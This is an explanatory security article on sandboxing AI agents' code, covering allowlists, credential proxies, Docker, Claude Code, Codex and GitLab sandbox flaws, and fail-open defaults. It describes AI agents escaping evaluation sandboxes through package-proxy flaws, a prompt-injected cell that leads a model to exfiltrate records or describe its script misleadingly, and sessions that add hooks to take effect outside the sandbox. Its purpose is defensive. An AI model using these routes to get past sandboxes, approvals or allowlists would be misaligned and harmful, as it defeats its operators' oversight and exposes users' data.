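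A private network can contain a lot that the guest code shouldn't reach. The shop's order database may well be on it, so putting the sandbox on that network to keep it off the internet could bring it closer to the shop's most valuable data.

Under open access, the code can contact any public address. Vercel Sandbox uses open access by default unless the customer requests a restriction. If the sandbox is attached to a customer's private network, the default also gives the code access to that network.

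### Keeping the filter out of the guest's reach

Guest code must not be able to change the policy that restricts it. Code in a microVM may have full administrator rights, which let it rewrite the guest's firewall rules and discard its proxy settings. Wiesen's first Codex prototype depended on such settings. In Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, the proxy is the only route out, so a program that ignores it can't connect to anything.

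In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, describes a scale for grading how strictly a control is enforced. The scale comes from a proposed taxonomy of agent sandboxes that appeared in March 2026 and is still under review. A control scores 0 if nothing enforces it; 1 if the program can ignore it; 2 if the program can't get around it from inside but an operator could reconfigure it; 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place; and 4 if it is a structural limit. Wiesen's prototype would score 1 for its network control, and a microVM without a network card would presumably score 4.

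Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't switch it off. If that code escaped to the host, it might be able to disable the firewall, whereas a firewall on a separate machine would keep working.

The scale also measures only how hard a rule is to bypass. A proxy can perfectly enforce an allowlist that includes a destination it shouldn't.

### What an approved service adds

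An allowlist limits which machines the sandbox can contact, but it doesn't limit what those machines do with the data they receive. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws this lesson from the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation sandbox had no direct internet access, but its allowlist included a package proxy (a server that fetches software packages) that was connected to the internet.

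The agents found two previously unknown flaws in the package proxy. One let them make the proxy fetch addresses they chose. The other, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let them turn read-only access into administrator rights. They compromised the proxy within about the first half hour of the test, even though its code was closed and not in their training data.

GitLab concludes that if a workload can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab has since described this as an agent borrowing the service's connectivity. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry but overlook that each entry is also software with its own flaws. Reporting on the analysis, InfoQ (2026) notes that this risk is an old one for conventional software, but that an agent can work out how to exploit whatever an approved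 service offers.

The same reasoning applies to GitLab's own sandbox for coding agents. It always allows four destinations, whatever list the customer writes: the sandbox's own machine, the host that runs its container, the customer's GitLab server and the service that coordinates GitLab's agents. The customer's GitLab server stores files for everyone who has an account on it, so access to it may let code in the sandbox exchange data with other people.

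An attacker can use an allowed service's connectivity without taking the service over, so GitLab's conclusion is too narrow for the shop. Suppose the shop keeps its reports on a large file-storage service, which is on its allowlist. The address in the planted cell isn't on the list, so the script can't send the records there. But the attacker may have an account with the same storage service. If the script saved the records to that account, it would contact only an approved domain, and the attacker could collect them later. The proxy would record an ordinary upload. A service that forwards data, such as an email service, would send the records straight to the attacker.

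Approving particular actions as well as destinations reduces this risk. The cloud version of Claude Code routes its exchanges with code repositories through a proxy that checks, for example, that Claude sends changes only to the branch the user configured. Vercel's customers can write rules for particular kinds of request to an approved domain, but requests that match no rule go through unchanged. A customer who wants to permit only one operation therefore also needs a final rule that rejects everything else. Vercel also advises customers to approve narrow, single-purpose hostnames where they can, because a broad one may cover other people's services.

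### The flaw in Vercel Sandbox

On 12 October 2026, the security firm AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox involving an approved server. Vercel had told customers that with an allowlist in place, "Everything else is denied by default." Tuttle wrote in August that code inside the sandbox "cannot modify or bypass the boundary". Vercel's documentation, last updated in September, recommended using the firewall to let untrusted code handle user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated".

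AIR showed that data could still reach a server the customer had not approved. According to Smalley, sending a specially made digital certificate to an approved server could cause that server to pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox itself contacted only the approved server, so its filter had no forbidden connection to block.

Vercel's narrower statement, that the firewall denies connections to unlisted destinations, was therefore still true of the sandbox's own connections, but its broader assurance about exfiltration was false. The documentation already warned, among other qualifications, that data can leave through an approved domain if the customer doesn't restrict what the code may do there. Tuttle's list of paths that sandbox designers overlook had also included a trusted package service that becomes a relay. Vercel knew about this general kind of leak before AIR published its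 example.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told his team it needed time to work out how. The leak had not been fixed when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October, and Vercel did not immediately respond to her request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule that out, particularly since it seemed to have existed for a long time.

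The flaw may have been present during a public test of the same firewall, if Hoffman is right about its age. In August, Vercel invited outside researchers to attack its sandbox in a two-week, $1 million bounty programme. The targets included defeating the firewall and reaching unauthorised destinations, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

Customers with private data in a sandbox could deny all traffic while they waited for a patch. The leak that Smalley describes needs an approved server to pass the data on, and no servers are approved under that policy.

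### What closing the network costs

Blocking all network traffic makes many tasks impractical. Tuttle's examples include copying a code repository, installing a library, calling an AI model and querying a database. The model in Cheng and colleagues' chemistry task could not have downloaded its Java runtime without a connection.

How much users lose when the network is closed depends heavily on the task. Calculating average order values and drawing a chart require only common data analysis libraries, which a provider can install in advance, and the customer table is already in the sandbox. The shop therefore loses almost nothing with the network closed, and the script can't send the records out directly or download a compromised package. For this kind of work, the network should be closed by default. The script could still calculate a wrong average, and the model's other tools would still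 have their own connections.

The choice is harder for coding agents, because software projects often depend on hundreds of packages that no provider could predict. A package mirror can help, but if it fetches packages from the internet on request, it has the same weakness as the proxy in the July incident, because the sandbox could reach the internet through it. A mirror with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection of its own can't relay anything to the outside, though someone has to review and update the packages.

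Another approach is to install packages first and close the network before any untrusted code runs. Vercel supports this by letting customers change the network policy of a running sandbox. Its example installs the packages, downloads a dataset, and then denies all traffic. If a compromised package left a program running after installation, that program would briefly have both the dataset and an open connection. Closing the network before bringing in the data is safer, if the product can pass files into the sandbox without using the sandbox's own connection.

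Changing the policy can also fail. According to Vercel's documentation, if the firewall can't apply the new policy to the running sandbox, the update stops and the policy isn't saved for later sessions either. The customer's software therefore has to confirm that the network is closed before it starts the untrusted code. If the packages are already installed, the customer can avoid the problem by setting the strict policy when creating the sandbox, so that no code runs without it.

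## Which files, credentials and earlier sessions can the code reach?

A closed network stops the script from uploading the customer table, but what the script can read or change depends on which files, credentials and leftovers from earlier sessions the sandbox lets it access.

### Reading and writing

A sandbox should control reading and writing separately, because code that can read a file can reveal its contents, while code that can write to it can destroy it, falsify it, or plant something in it that another program later runs. The shop's script has to read the customer table and write a chart, but it doesn't need to change the table. If the sandbox attaches the table read-only, a faulty script can't overwrite the only copy.

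Codex's default profile lets commands read almost anything the user's account can read, but it limits writing to the unprotected parts of the project folder and blocks network access.

In its November 2026 account of the sandbox, OpenAI justifies such broad read access by saying that development tools need files from across the machine. A compiler may need libraries and settings from outside the project, and hiding them would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI concedes that commands may then also be able to read sensitive files, such as configuration files containing API keys (credentials for online services).

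The profile relies on the closed network to keep those keys on the laptop. A developer who opens the network so that Codex can download a library weakens the protection of every file the commands can read. Even a command with no network connection can leak a key if it prints the key and the agent passes that output to the model, which runs in the cloud.

A key that the model has seen can also end up in the code it writes. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese article on an incident analysis by Docker, describes how an agent writing code for an online service reads the project's settings file to learn the keys' names, and the real values then end up in generated settings, tests or the project's history. The article cites the security firm GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted code leaks secrets about twice as often as other code, although that comparison doesn't show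 how the secrets got there.

An attack on 26 August 2025 showed how much code running under a developer's account can read. Attackers published a malicious version of Nx, a tool for building software. It made coding agents already installed on developers' machines search for secrets, with the developers' own rights and without asking for confirmation. GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 compromised repositories. The attackers also used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on the machines. Codex's default profile would limit what such an agent could write and send, but it would allow much of the same searching.

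The alternative is to give the code access only to what it needs. Willison's prototypes run commands in a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the user chooses. The commands can't reach keys elsewhere on the laptop, but they also can't use the developer's installed tools unless someone adds them. Codex users can also choose narrower profiles, such as OpenAI's example for sorting photos, which lets commands read and change only the pictures folder. A narrow profile would hardly hinder the calculation of the shop's averages.

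Users can also let commands write to more folders. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI adds a general development folder, so a command that starts in one project can change files in another.

Limits on where code can write sometimes fail as well. IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reports that researchers at the firm Accomplish found a flaw in Codex's file-editing tool that allowed writing outside the project folder. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.149.0 of the command-line program, within eight days of the report. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw of severity 5.7 out of 10 in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's machine. A host folder that the user had attached as read-only remained writable because the product applied the restriction inside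 the microVM but not on the host's side of the connection.

Shared folders are a weak point for microVMs because the host must run software to handle the guest's file requests. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* listed 12 published flaws in the product by mid-November 2026, and about half involved files or folders that the sandbox and host share or copy. The worst, rated 9.4 and published on 15 September, let a malicious guest on macOS read or change host files outside the shared folder. As with the engines compared earlier, the count partly reflects how hard people have looked for flaws.

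### Three ways to give code access to a service

Suppose the employee wants the averages to come from the shop's order database instead of an uploaded table. The database accepts requests only with a valid credential, which the shop can supply in three ways.

| Design | What the guest code holds | What hostile code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential placed inside the sandbox | The key itself | Copy the key and, if it can get the copy out, let others use it until the shop revokes it |
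| Role attached to the sandbox | Temporary credentials, issued on request | Do anything the role permits, and let others use copied credentials until they expire |
| Proxy outside that adds the credential | A placeholder | Make any request the proxy allows while the sandbox runs |

The surrounding software can place a credential inside the sandbox in a file or an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest method and the least secure, because the customer has to trust the code not to leak the key. A key can also leak without hostile code. Docker's security announcements describe two flaws in its desktop software, fixed in April and July 2025, that left environment variables in log files.

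Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works, but an attacker may need only seconds. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis planted decoy keys in 300 public container images (packaged copies of software). In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. Anyone could download these images, so a key stolen from a private sandbox might go unused for longer.

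The same experiment supports narrow permissions. Bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, but nobody spent anything with the restricted keys. The shop could create a database account that can only read orders, which would limit the damage under all three designs.

With a role, the cloud platform identifies the sandbox as a particular machine and issues temporary credentials to programs on it that request them, often through the metadata address. The shop then has no permanent key that could leak. Cloudflare describes a related design in which the sandbox holds a token that proves its identity and exchanges it for a very short-lived access token. The operator can cancel the identity token when the task ends, but many services don't accept such tokens.

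The platform can't distinguish the shop's script from one that follows the planted cell, because both run in the same sandbox. The role's permissions therefore determine how much harm the code can do. Broad roles rarely block legitimate work, but they also give hostile code more access, which is a concern with Amazon's AgentCore.

A proxy can keep credentials away from the code. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the host and intercepts each outgoing request. If the request is for a service with a stored credential, the proxy writes the real key into the request before forwarding it. Code in the sandbox has access only to a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". According to OpenAI's reference page, its hosted containers have a related setting that ties each secret to one domain on the allowlist.

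Like a filtering proxy that inspects encrypted traffic, this proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add the key, as Lens' *Credential Bindings* explains for another product with this design. It therefore handles both the keys and the readable contents of the requests, and a flaw in it can expose either one even if the code never escapes the sandbox.

Guest code can also misuse a credential it can't read. If the proxy adds the database key to every database request, a hostile script can send a request to delete every order. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and send code to repositories, has the same limitation. The private keys stay on the host, but code in the sandbox can have the host sign with them. Network rules still limit which machines the code can contact.

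By default, Docker makes a stored service credential available to every sandbox on the machine, so a GitHub token stored for one project may also be usable in a sandbox used for other work. Developers can instead tie a credential to a single sandbox, which is safer when only one task needs it.

The proxy must also control what it returns to the code. According to stack.watch, a flaw published on 8 October 2026 (severity 6.7) could return real access tokens to code in a Docker sandbox when a user logged in to a service. Another flaw published that day (severity 5.9) let code add its own credential to an approved request. The service might then process the request under an attacker's account and expose the data in it. As with the storage service in the shop's allowlist, the destination is approved but the account belongs to someone else.

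A proxy is still the best of the three designs for code that may be hostile, because it leaves the code no key to steal and can refuse individual requests. The shop should also use the read-only database account, in case the proxy approves a request it should refuse.

### When the proxy sent keys to the wrong place

Docker Sandboxes had a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in the part of this design that decides where a key may go. The flaw involved kits, packages that define an agent's settings, including its network access, credentials and start-up commands. Other people can publish kits, so the first time a developer runs one, Docker asks which credentials the kit may use and which domains may receive them.

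Docker's documentation stated that the software "asks for approval when a kit requests domains that the existing binding doesn't cover", where the binding is the record of what the developer approved. A tester could check this guarantee by adding an unapproved domain to a kit and seeing whether a prompt appears.

Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found that the guarantee was false. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report, explains that on later runs the software checked whether the developer had approved the service but no longer checked the destination. If an update to an approved kit named a different server, the proxy could send the real key there without asking the developer again. The log recorded an ordinary allowed connection and didn't show that the proxy had added a key.

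The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. According to PCQuest, 13 integrations shared the faulty code: OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google, Cursor, Copilot, Devin, Droid, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy demonstrated the leak with a test Anthropic credential, but the findings don't confirm that it was widely exploited. These details come from press accounts of Kennedy's research, not from a Docker advisory.

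The proxy on the host already had the key and sent it out, so guest code didn't need to reach the host's kernel or read the host's files. The microVM did not fail, and a stronger virtual machine would not have helped. Version 0.55.0 fixes the check instead. It adds a key only for destinations the developer approved for that type of credential, and treats an approval without destinations as missing.

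In August, Docker's *Manage credentials* said that kits in an older format received their credentials without a recorded approval. By mid-November, Docker required approval for every third-party kit, but affected versions still did not enforce the approved destinations.

Docker also added signatures for kits, with an optional setting to enforce them, according to its release notes. The check on destinations is still necessary because a signature can show that an update came from the expected publisher, but not that the update sends keys to the right place, particularly if someone has compromised the publisher. Updating doesn't protect a key that has already leaked, so anyone who ran third-party kits on an affected version should replace the keys those kits could use.

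### Files that trusted programs open later

Code can affect the host without a connection or a credential if a program outside the sandbox trusts a file that the code wrote. The altered package that OpenAI warns of in Codex is one such file. OpenAI's example is Prettier, a source code formatter. The editor runs the project's copy of Prettier whenever the developer saves a file, so an altered copy runs with the editor's rights.

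The developer could easily miss the change. Git, which tracks changes to a project, often ignores folders of installed packages, so the altered file might not appear in its list of changes. OpenAI relies on training as well as the sandbox to keep the model from making such a change. This gives less protection against a compromised package, which can make the change itself when a command runs it.

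Other coding agents have the same problem as Codex. In July 2026, the security firm Pillar Security published research on sandbox escapes in four coding agents, which Fadilpašić (2026) covered for TechRadar in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. According to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, the methods relied on tools outside the sandboxes later trusting files that code had written inside them, and did not break the sandboxes themselves.

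Docker's microVMs have this weakness too, since by default they work directly on the developer's project folder. Docker warns that scripts Git runs automatically and a project's build commands can carry changes back to the host. Docker's own software once ran some Git commands on the host that obeyed settings a sandbox could have changed, which could start a program outside the microVM. According to stack.watch, this flaw has a severity of 7.1 and was fixed in version 0.50.0.

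Docker can also give the agent a separate copy of the project. The developer can then review the changes before accepting them, but has to check scripts and settings as well as source code. Installed packages are harder to review by hand, so it is safer to discard the sandbox's copies and reinstall the packages from a trusted source.

Hosted sandboxes can produce dangerous files as well. If the shop's chart is an interactive web page rather than an image, it contains code that runs in the employee's browser, which probably has an internet connection. A script that couldn't send the customer records out of the sandbox could embed them in the page, along with code that sends them when the employee opens it. The shop can avoid this by accepting only image files for charts or by opening interactive charts in a viewer with no network access.

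### What one session leaves for the next

A sandbox that lasts beyond one command saves time. If the employee asks for median order values after seeing the averages, the next script can use the table that the first one loaded. OpenAI's hosted containers expire after a set period without activity, which is 20 minutes in the reference page's example.

Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes longer-lived sandboxes. A developer's software requests a sandbox by name, and the same name always returns the same sandbox. The sandbox sleeps when idle and wakes when a new request arrives.

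When a sandbox is reused, a script may find files that an earlier task left behind, or values still in a Python session's memory. If the earlier task installed a compromised library, later tasks may also load it and produce wrong averages, even if their own data contains nothing suspicious.

The application's developer often decides who shares a sandbox. Suppose the shop's assistant names its sandboxes after departments, so that two people in the same department share one. Both would then get the same files, including a salary table that only one of them should see. The provider's boundary between tenants wouldn't prevent this, because both people belong to the same customer. A new sandbox for each user and task would, but the application would have to start it and copy the files in again each time.

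Separate sandboxes can still share storage. Docker keeps a common store of skills, which are instructions that agents load for particular tasks. According to @IT, supported agents can read and change this store unless the user turns off sharing when creating a sandbox. If hostile code alters a skill in one sandbox, that skill can then influence an agent in another.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox that a provider or developer can use to start it again. It usually contains the disk and sometimes the memory, including any keys that a program loaded but never saved to a file. Every sandbox started from that snapshot inherits those keys, along with any files and altered libraries. The safest time to take a snapshot is after installing trusted packages but before adding any user data or credentials.

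A sandbox that keeps its data after a restart also has to keep its restrictions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw in which Docker Sandboxes blocked one type of network traffic when it created a network, but didn't restore the block for existing sandboxes after its background software restarted. The flaw affected versions from 0.14.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.33.0. stack.watch reports a milder case, in which a service inside a sandbox could become reachable again after a restart even though the user had removed its connection to the host.

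Deleting a container may not delete every copy of its data. OpenAI's tool copies uploaded files into the container, so the originals may remain. Snapshots, downloaded results, logs and customer records that a script printed into the conversation with the model may remain too. The shop needs to know the retention period (how long the provider keeps the data) for each kind of copy. This varies between providers and is different from the expiry time, after which the shop can no longer use the sandbox.

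Removing a credential doesn't always end the code's access. When a user deletes a key tied to one sandbox in Docker Sandboxes, that sandbox goes back to using the general key for the same service, if one exists. Deleting the sandbox doesn't cancel a key that the code has already copied, so the user has to revoke that key with the service that issued it.

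## What does the sandbox leave uncovered, and what happens when it fails to start?

In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, the kind a user could type into a terminal. The agent's other actions run outside it, though a developer who reads that the agent "is sandboxed" could reasonably assume that the sandbox covers everything it does.

Suppose the shop's employee analyses the customer table with Claude Code on a laptop. Claude runs its script through a shell command, so the sandbox limits where the script can write and what it can contact. But the shell sandbox doesn't restrict Claude when it changes a file with its own editing tool, fetches a web page, or queries the shop's order database through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

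### What each option encloses

Claude's own tools for reading, editing and fetching run inside the Claude Code process. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that they don't start arbitrary programs and that permission rules determine which files and domains they can use. MCP servers and hooks are separate programs that run on the host without any of the sandbox's limits. Hooks are commands that the user sets to run automatically at certain points in a session.

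If the planted cell leads Claude to try to edit a file outside the project, a permission rule can still block the edit. If Claude sends a harmful request to the order database's MCP server and the permission rules allow it, the server acts with whatever rights the employee gave it.

To put all of this behind one boundary, the user has to enclose the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic lists five ways to do this besides the built-in sandbox.

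| Option | What it encloses | What separates it from the host | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shell sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Operating-system rules | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process, including file tools, hooks and MCP servers | The same operating-system rules | Low |
| Dev container | The full development environment | A Docker container that the code editor manages | Medium |
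| Custom container | The full development environment | A container with the user's own settings | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | A separate kernel | High |
| Cloud session | A full operating system | A virtual machine, normally run by Anthropic | None, but it requires a subscription |

The sandbox runtime covers far more of what the agent does than the built-in sandbox does, but it is no harder to break out of because both use the same Seatbelt and bubblewrap restrictions. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview.

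None of the six options keeps the customer table from the model. With or without a sandbox, Claude Code sends Anthropic or another model provider the user's prompts and the files that Claude reads.

Coverage can also vary by operating system. The runtime blocks writes to certain risky files, such as the scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects these files in projects that the agent creates or downloads during the session. On Linux it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect any created later. Anthropic therefore tells Linux users to review everything created during an unattended run.

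### Isolation in eleven coding agents

Other agent programs besides Claude Code also leave part of the isolation to their users. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agent programs to see how each one works, including how it isolates commands. They chose programs that differed in design philosophy, maturity and market position. Four come from large model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral), and the other seven are open-source projects. One of the seven, OpenClaw, is a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents and was included for contrast.

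| Agents | Isolation found in the study |
|---|---|
| Codex, Gemini CLI | Operating-system sandboxing on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | An operating-system sandbox that the user has to turn on |
| OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes | Containers or other environments that the operator selects; Hermes adds no isolation when it runs commands locally |
| Pi | None built in, but users can add it through extensions |
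| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Most of the source code dates from July 2026, but Barbaste and colleagues had only a March snapshot of Claude Code, and they caution that the current program may differ. They chose the systems for variety, so the table can't show what share of agents in use have a sandbox. Reading source code can show that a mechanism exists, but not whether it withstands an attack.

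The new edition of the study refutes an idea suggested by the earlier one, that a project might need to reach a certain size before it could build a sandbox. The earlier edition covered eight of these systems, and the two largest were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. In the new edition, Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither includes any operating-system isolation. Their developers put the effort into other controls.

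OpenCode parses each shell command and checks it against permission rules. By default, it allows nearly everything inside the project folder and asks before touching files outside it. Hermes scans documents, stored memories and tool descriptions for signs of prompt injection, and checks commands against 47 patterns its developers consider dangerous.

Unlike a sandbox, these controls have to identify danger before a command runs, often from the command's text. The command that runs the shop's script looks the same whether the script computes averages or deletes the employee's documents. A sandbox protects files outside its writable folders in both cases.

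In OpenCode's source code, "sandbox" refers to a Git worktree, a second working copy of a project. A worktree keeps an agent's edits separate from the developer's, but programs that run in it have all of the developer's permissions, so the word can mislead someone who searches the code for it.

Pi's developers left isolation out on purpose. They argue that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's shell sandbox could be misunderstood this way, since a user might turn it on and wrongly assume that it also covers MCP servers. But this risk is mainly a reason to describe a partial sandbox accurately. Leaving the sandbox out avoids a false sense of security, but it means that Pi's tools run with all of the user's rights unless the user adds an extension.

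### Running anyway, or refusing

Even a sandbox that covers the right actions gives no protection if it fails to start. A required program may be missing, the operating system may not support the sandbox, or the sandbox may need to create namespaces on a machine whose administrator has blocked them. The software around it must then either fail open, running the code unprotected, or fail closed, refusing to run it.

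Anthropic says that, by default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing if its sandbox can't start. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes it refuse to run them unsandboxed. Anthropic intends this setting for organisations that manage their developers' machines and require the sandbox.

The separate sandbox runtime, by contrast, refuses to start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. But if the default settings file doesn't exist, the runtime starts anyway, blocks the network and allows writing in only a few folders. That fallback is cautious about connections and writes, but it lacks any rules the user had written against reading particular files. Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded.

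There is also a middle course, in which the software runs the code with whatever protection is left. mistral.rs, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine and can execute the Python code they write, does this by default. Its Linux sandbox combines several layers, including namespaces, Landlock and seccomp. mistral.rs' *Sandbox*, the program's documentation, describes three modes:

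- `auto`, the default for the command line and settings files, uses the layers that are available on Linux and macOS. On other systems it applies no sandbox and logs a warning.
- `on` stops with an error if file isolation, or the network isolation that the user requested, is missing.
- `off` removes every layer and logs a warning.

By default, the sandbox lets code connect only to services on the same machine, and on Linux it uses a network namespace to enforce this. In `auto` mode, if the host doesn't allow a network namespace, the sandbox continues without one. The remaining seccomp rules block only a few special types of connection, so the code could presumably reach the internet while other layers still protected the files. The user can avoid this by setting the network to the stricter "none", which blocks connections through seccomp instead. Unless the mode is `on`, that protection is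 also lost if seccomp is unavailable.

On macOS, mistral.rs accepts limits on memory, processor time and number of processes but doesn't enforce them. The documentation describes strict mode (`on`) as a check for file and network isolation, so it may not detect the missing resource limits. The Python interface has no sandbox unless the developer supplies a policy, so moving a working set-up from the command line to a Python script could remove the protection.

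### GitLab's warning and its strict setting

On a laptop, the person who started the agent may see a warning. GitLab's agents can also run remotely, as automated jobs on machines called runners, where the warning goes into a job log. GitLab calls these jobs flows and isolates them with Anthropic's sandbox runtime. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists three conditions for this protection: the container image must include the runtime, the session must run on a runner, and the job must be able to create user and mount namespaces.

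By default, the flow runs without the sandbox if the runtime is missing or can't create it. The job can then contact any destination that the runner can reach, and neither the project's allowlist nor the administrator's network settings apply. GitLab calls this a "graceful fallback" and lists it among the sandbox's protections, though a later GitLab article says that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected."

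Security measures can interfere with the sandbox. GitLab offers a hardened image that runs without administrator rights, but the sandbox's set-up step failed on it because it tried to create a folder that only an administrator could create. GitLab fixed this by moving the folder to a location where any user can create one. GitLab notes that the sandbox on this image also needs the runner's host to let ordinary users create namespaces, which some administrators disable for security reasons.

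GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail when the sandbox is unavailable. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and an administrator can do so for a whole self-managed installation. Projects can't turn it off in their own configuration files. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8, so for several releases customers had to notice the warning or restrict the runner's network themselves.

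The setting has a weakness that GitLab acknowledges. It checks for a command named `srt`, the name of the sandbox runtime. A project that uses a custom image or a set-up script controls which program has that name, so the check can pass without showing that the program isolates anything. GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for such projects. (It also publishes a test that customers can run to see what their sandbox enforces.)

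The sandbox does not cover set-up scripts, even when it starts correctly. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, these scripts run before the sandbox is in place and can read all of the flow's environment variables, including access tokens belonging to the user who started the flow. Anyone who can change a project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs with a colleague's credentials. GitLab reads that file only from the project's default branch and recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to it.

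GitLab also suggests limiting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the runner's host, or with the equivalent network policy in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. This is the better safeguard for projects with custom images, because it works whether or not the sandbox starts and the project's own files don't control it.

### Who may switch the sandbox off

Users can also make exceptions to a sandbox that has started correctly. In Claude Code, they can list commands that always run outside the sandbox and choose whether a command that fails inside it may run again outside it. If they allow this, Claude can examine the failure and request the rerun itself. The request goes through the normal permission process, so the user usually has to approve it.

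Approval protects users only if they check what they are approving. Suppose a script fails because the sandbox blocked a connection, and Claude asks to run it again outside. The connection may have been meant to download a chart library, or to send the customer records to the address in the planted cell. The employee would have to read the script to find out. Claude's explanation is not much help, because a model that has followed the planted instruction may also describe the script misleadingly.

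Anthropic uses approval fatigue as an argument for sandboxing. A person who approves dozens of commands an hour is a weak check. A sandbox reduces the number of requests, but users won't necessarily read the remaining ones more carefully. A rare request to leave the sandbox may get more attention, provided the software makes it look different from a routine one.

Some developers have a model review actions. In Codex, Barbaste and colleagues found a component called Guardian that checks planned commands against a written policy when they would otherwise need the user's approval. If Guardian takes too long or returns a malformed answer, Codex treats this as a refusal. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a classifier in place of approval prompts. Anthropic describes it as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and recommends adding isolation for unattended work.

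Claude Code also has an option that skips nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic says users should always combine it with a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, because the shell sandbox alone leaves too much uncovered. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code does not start with this option if run with administrator rights.

An agent must not be able to grant itself an exception. Hermes has an option for skipping approvals, which it reads only once, at start-up, so that a malicious instruction can't change it during a session. Even when approvals are skipped, Hermes blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns, such as commands that erase the whole disk.

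A user who runs Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime must let it write to its own configuration folder. Unless the user blocks writes to the sensitive files there, a session could add a hook, a permission rule or an MCP server that takes effect outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. This is the same weakness as the altered package in a Codex project folder. InfoQ reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls it a "trust handoff" flaw.

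Organisations can make some of these decisions for their developers by distributing settings that users can't loosen. But the shell sandbox, which covers the least of the options in Anthropic's list, is the only one that Claude Code can enforce itself. To require a container or virtual machine, an organisation needs other software that stops developers from running Claude Code elsewhere.

### Should a sandbox be optional?

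Vendors leave the choice to users partly because sandboxes break some legitimate work. Claude Code's Linux sandbox stops developers who run Linux inside Windows from starting Windows programs. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes flows that wasted time trying to reach MCP servers that the sandbox's network rules blocked. A container may also prevent the sandbox from starting in its normal form, so running the agent inside one can require the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting.

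If the sandbox were compulsory, some of these users would probably switch to an agent without one. Developers who don't worry much about security may still turn on an optional sandbox if it is convenient. Anthropic promotes its version partly as a way to work with fewer interruptions.

GitLab defends failing open by default because flows keep running and customers get an alert in the log. Critics can answer that a user who turned the sandbox on has already made the choice, and failing open overrides it. The alert also helps only if someone reads it in time. A flow could send out the shop's records within seconds, and people are least likely to open the log of a job that succeeds.

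The critics are right that unattended jobs should fail by default when their sandbox is missing. The failure delays the work, but someone who can fix the runner will notice it. The right default is less clear on a laptop, where the developer is present and may only want to ask a question about the code. There, Claude Code could start without its sandbox and block only shell commands, or it could ask the developer to agree to run without the sandbox before the first shell command.

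## What happened when Amazon's documentation and its sandbox disagreed?

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running AI agents, includes a tool that runs code in a sandbox. AWS described one of the tool's network settings as complete isolation, but code running under that setting could send data out through domain name lookups. AWS took more than seven months after the first report to fix this, and for part of that time it planned to change only the description.

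### The service and its network modes

The tool, AgentCore Code Interpreter, runs Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and shell commands for an agent. AWS News' *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* (2025), a summary of the launch post of 1 August 2025, presents isolated environments as one of the tool's main features. The shop could build its assistant on this service and run the average order value calculations there.

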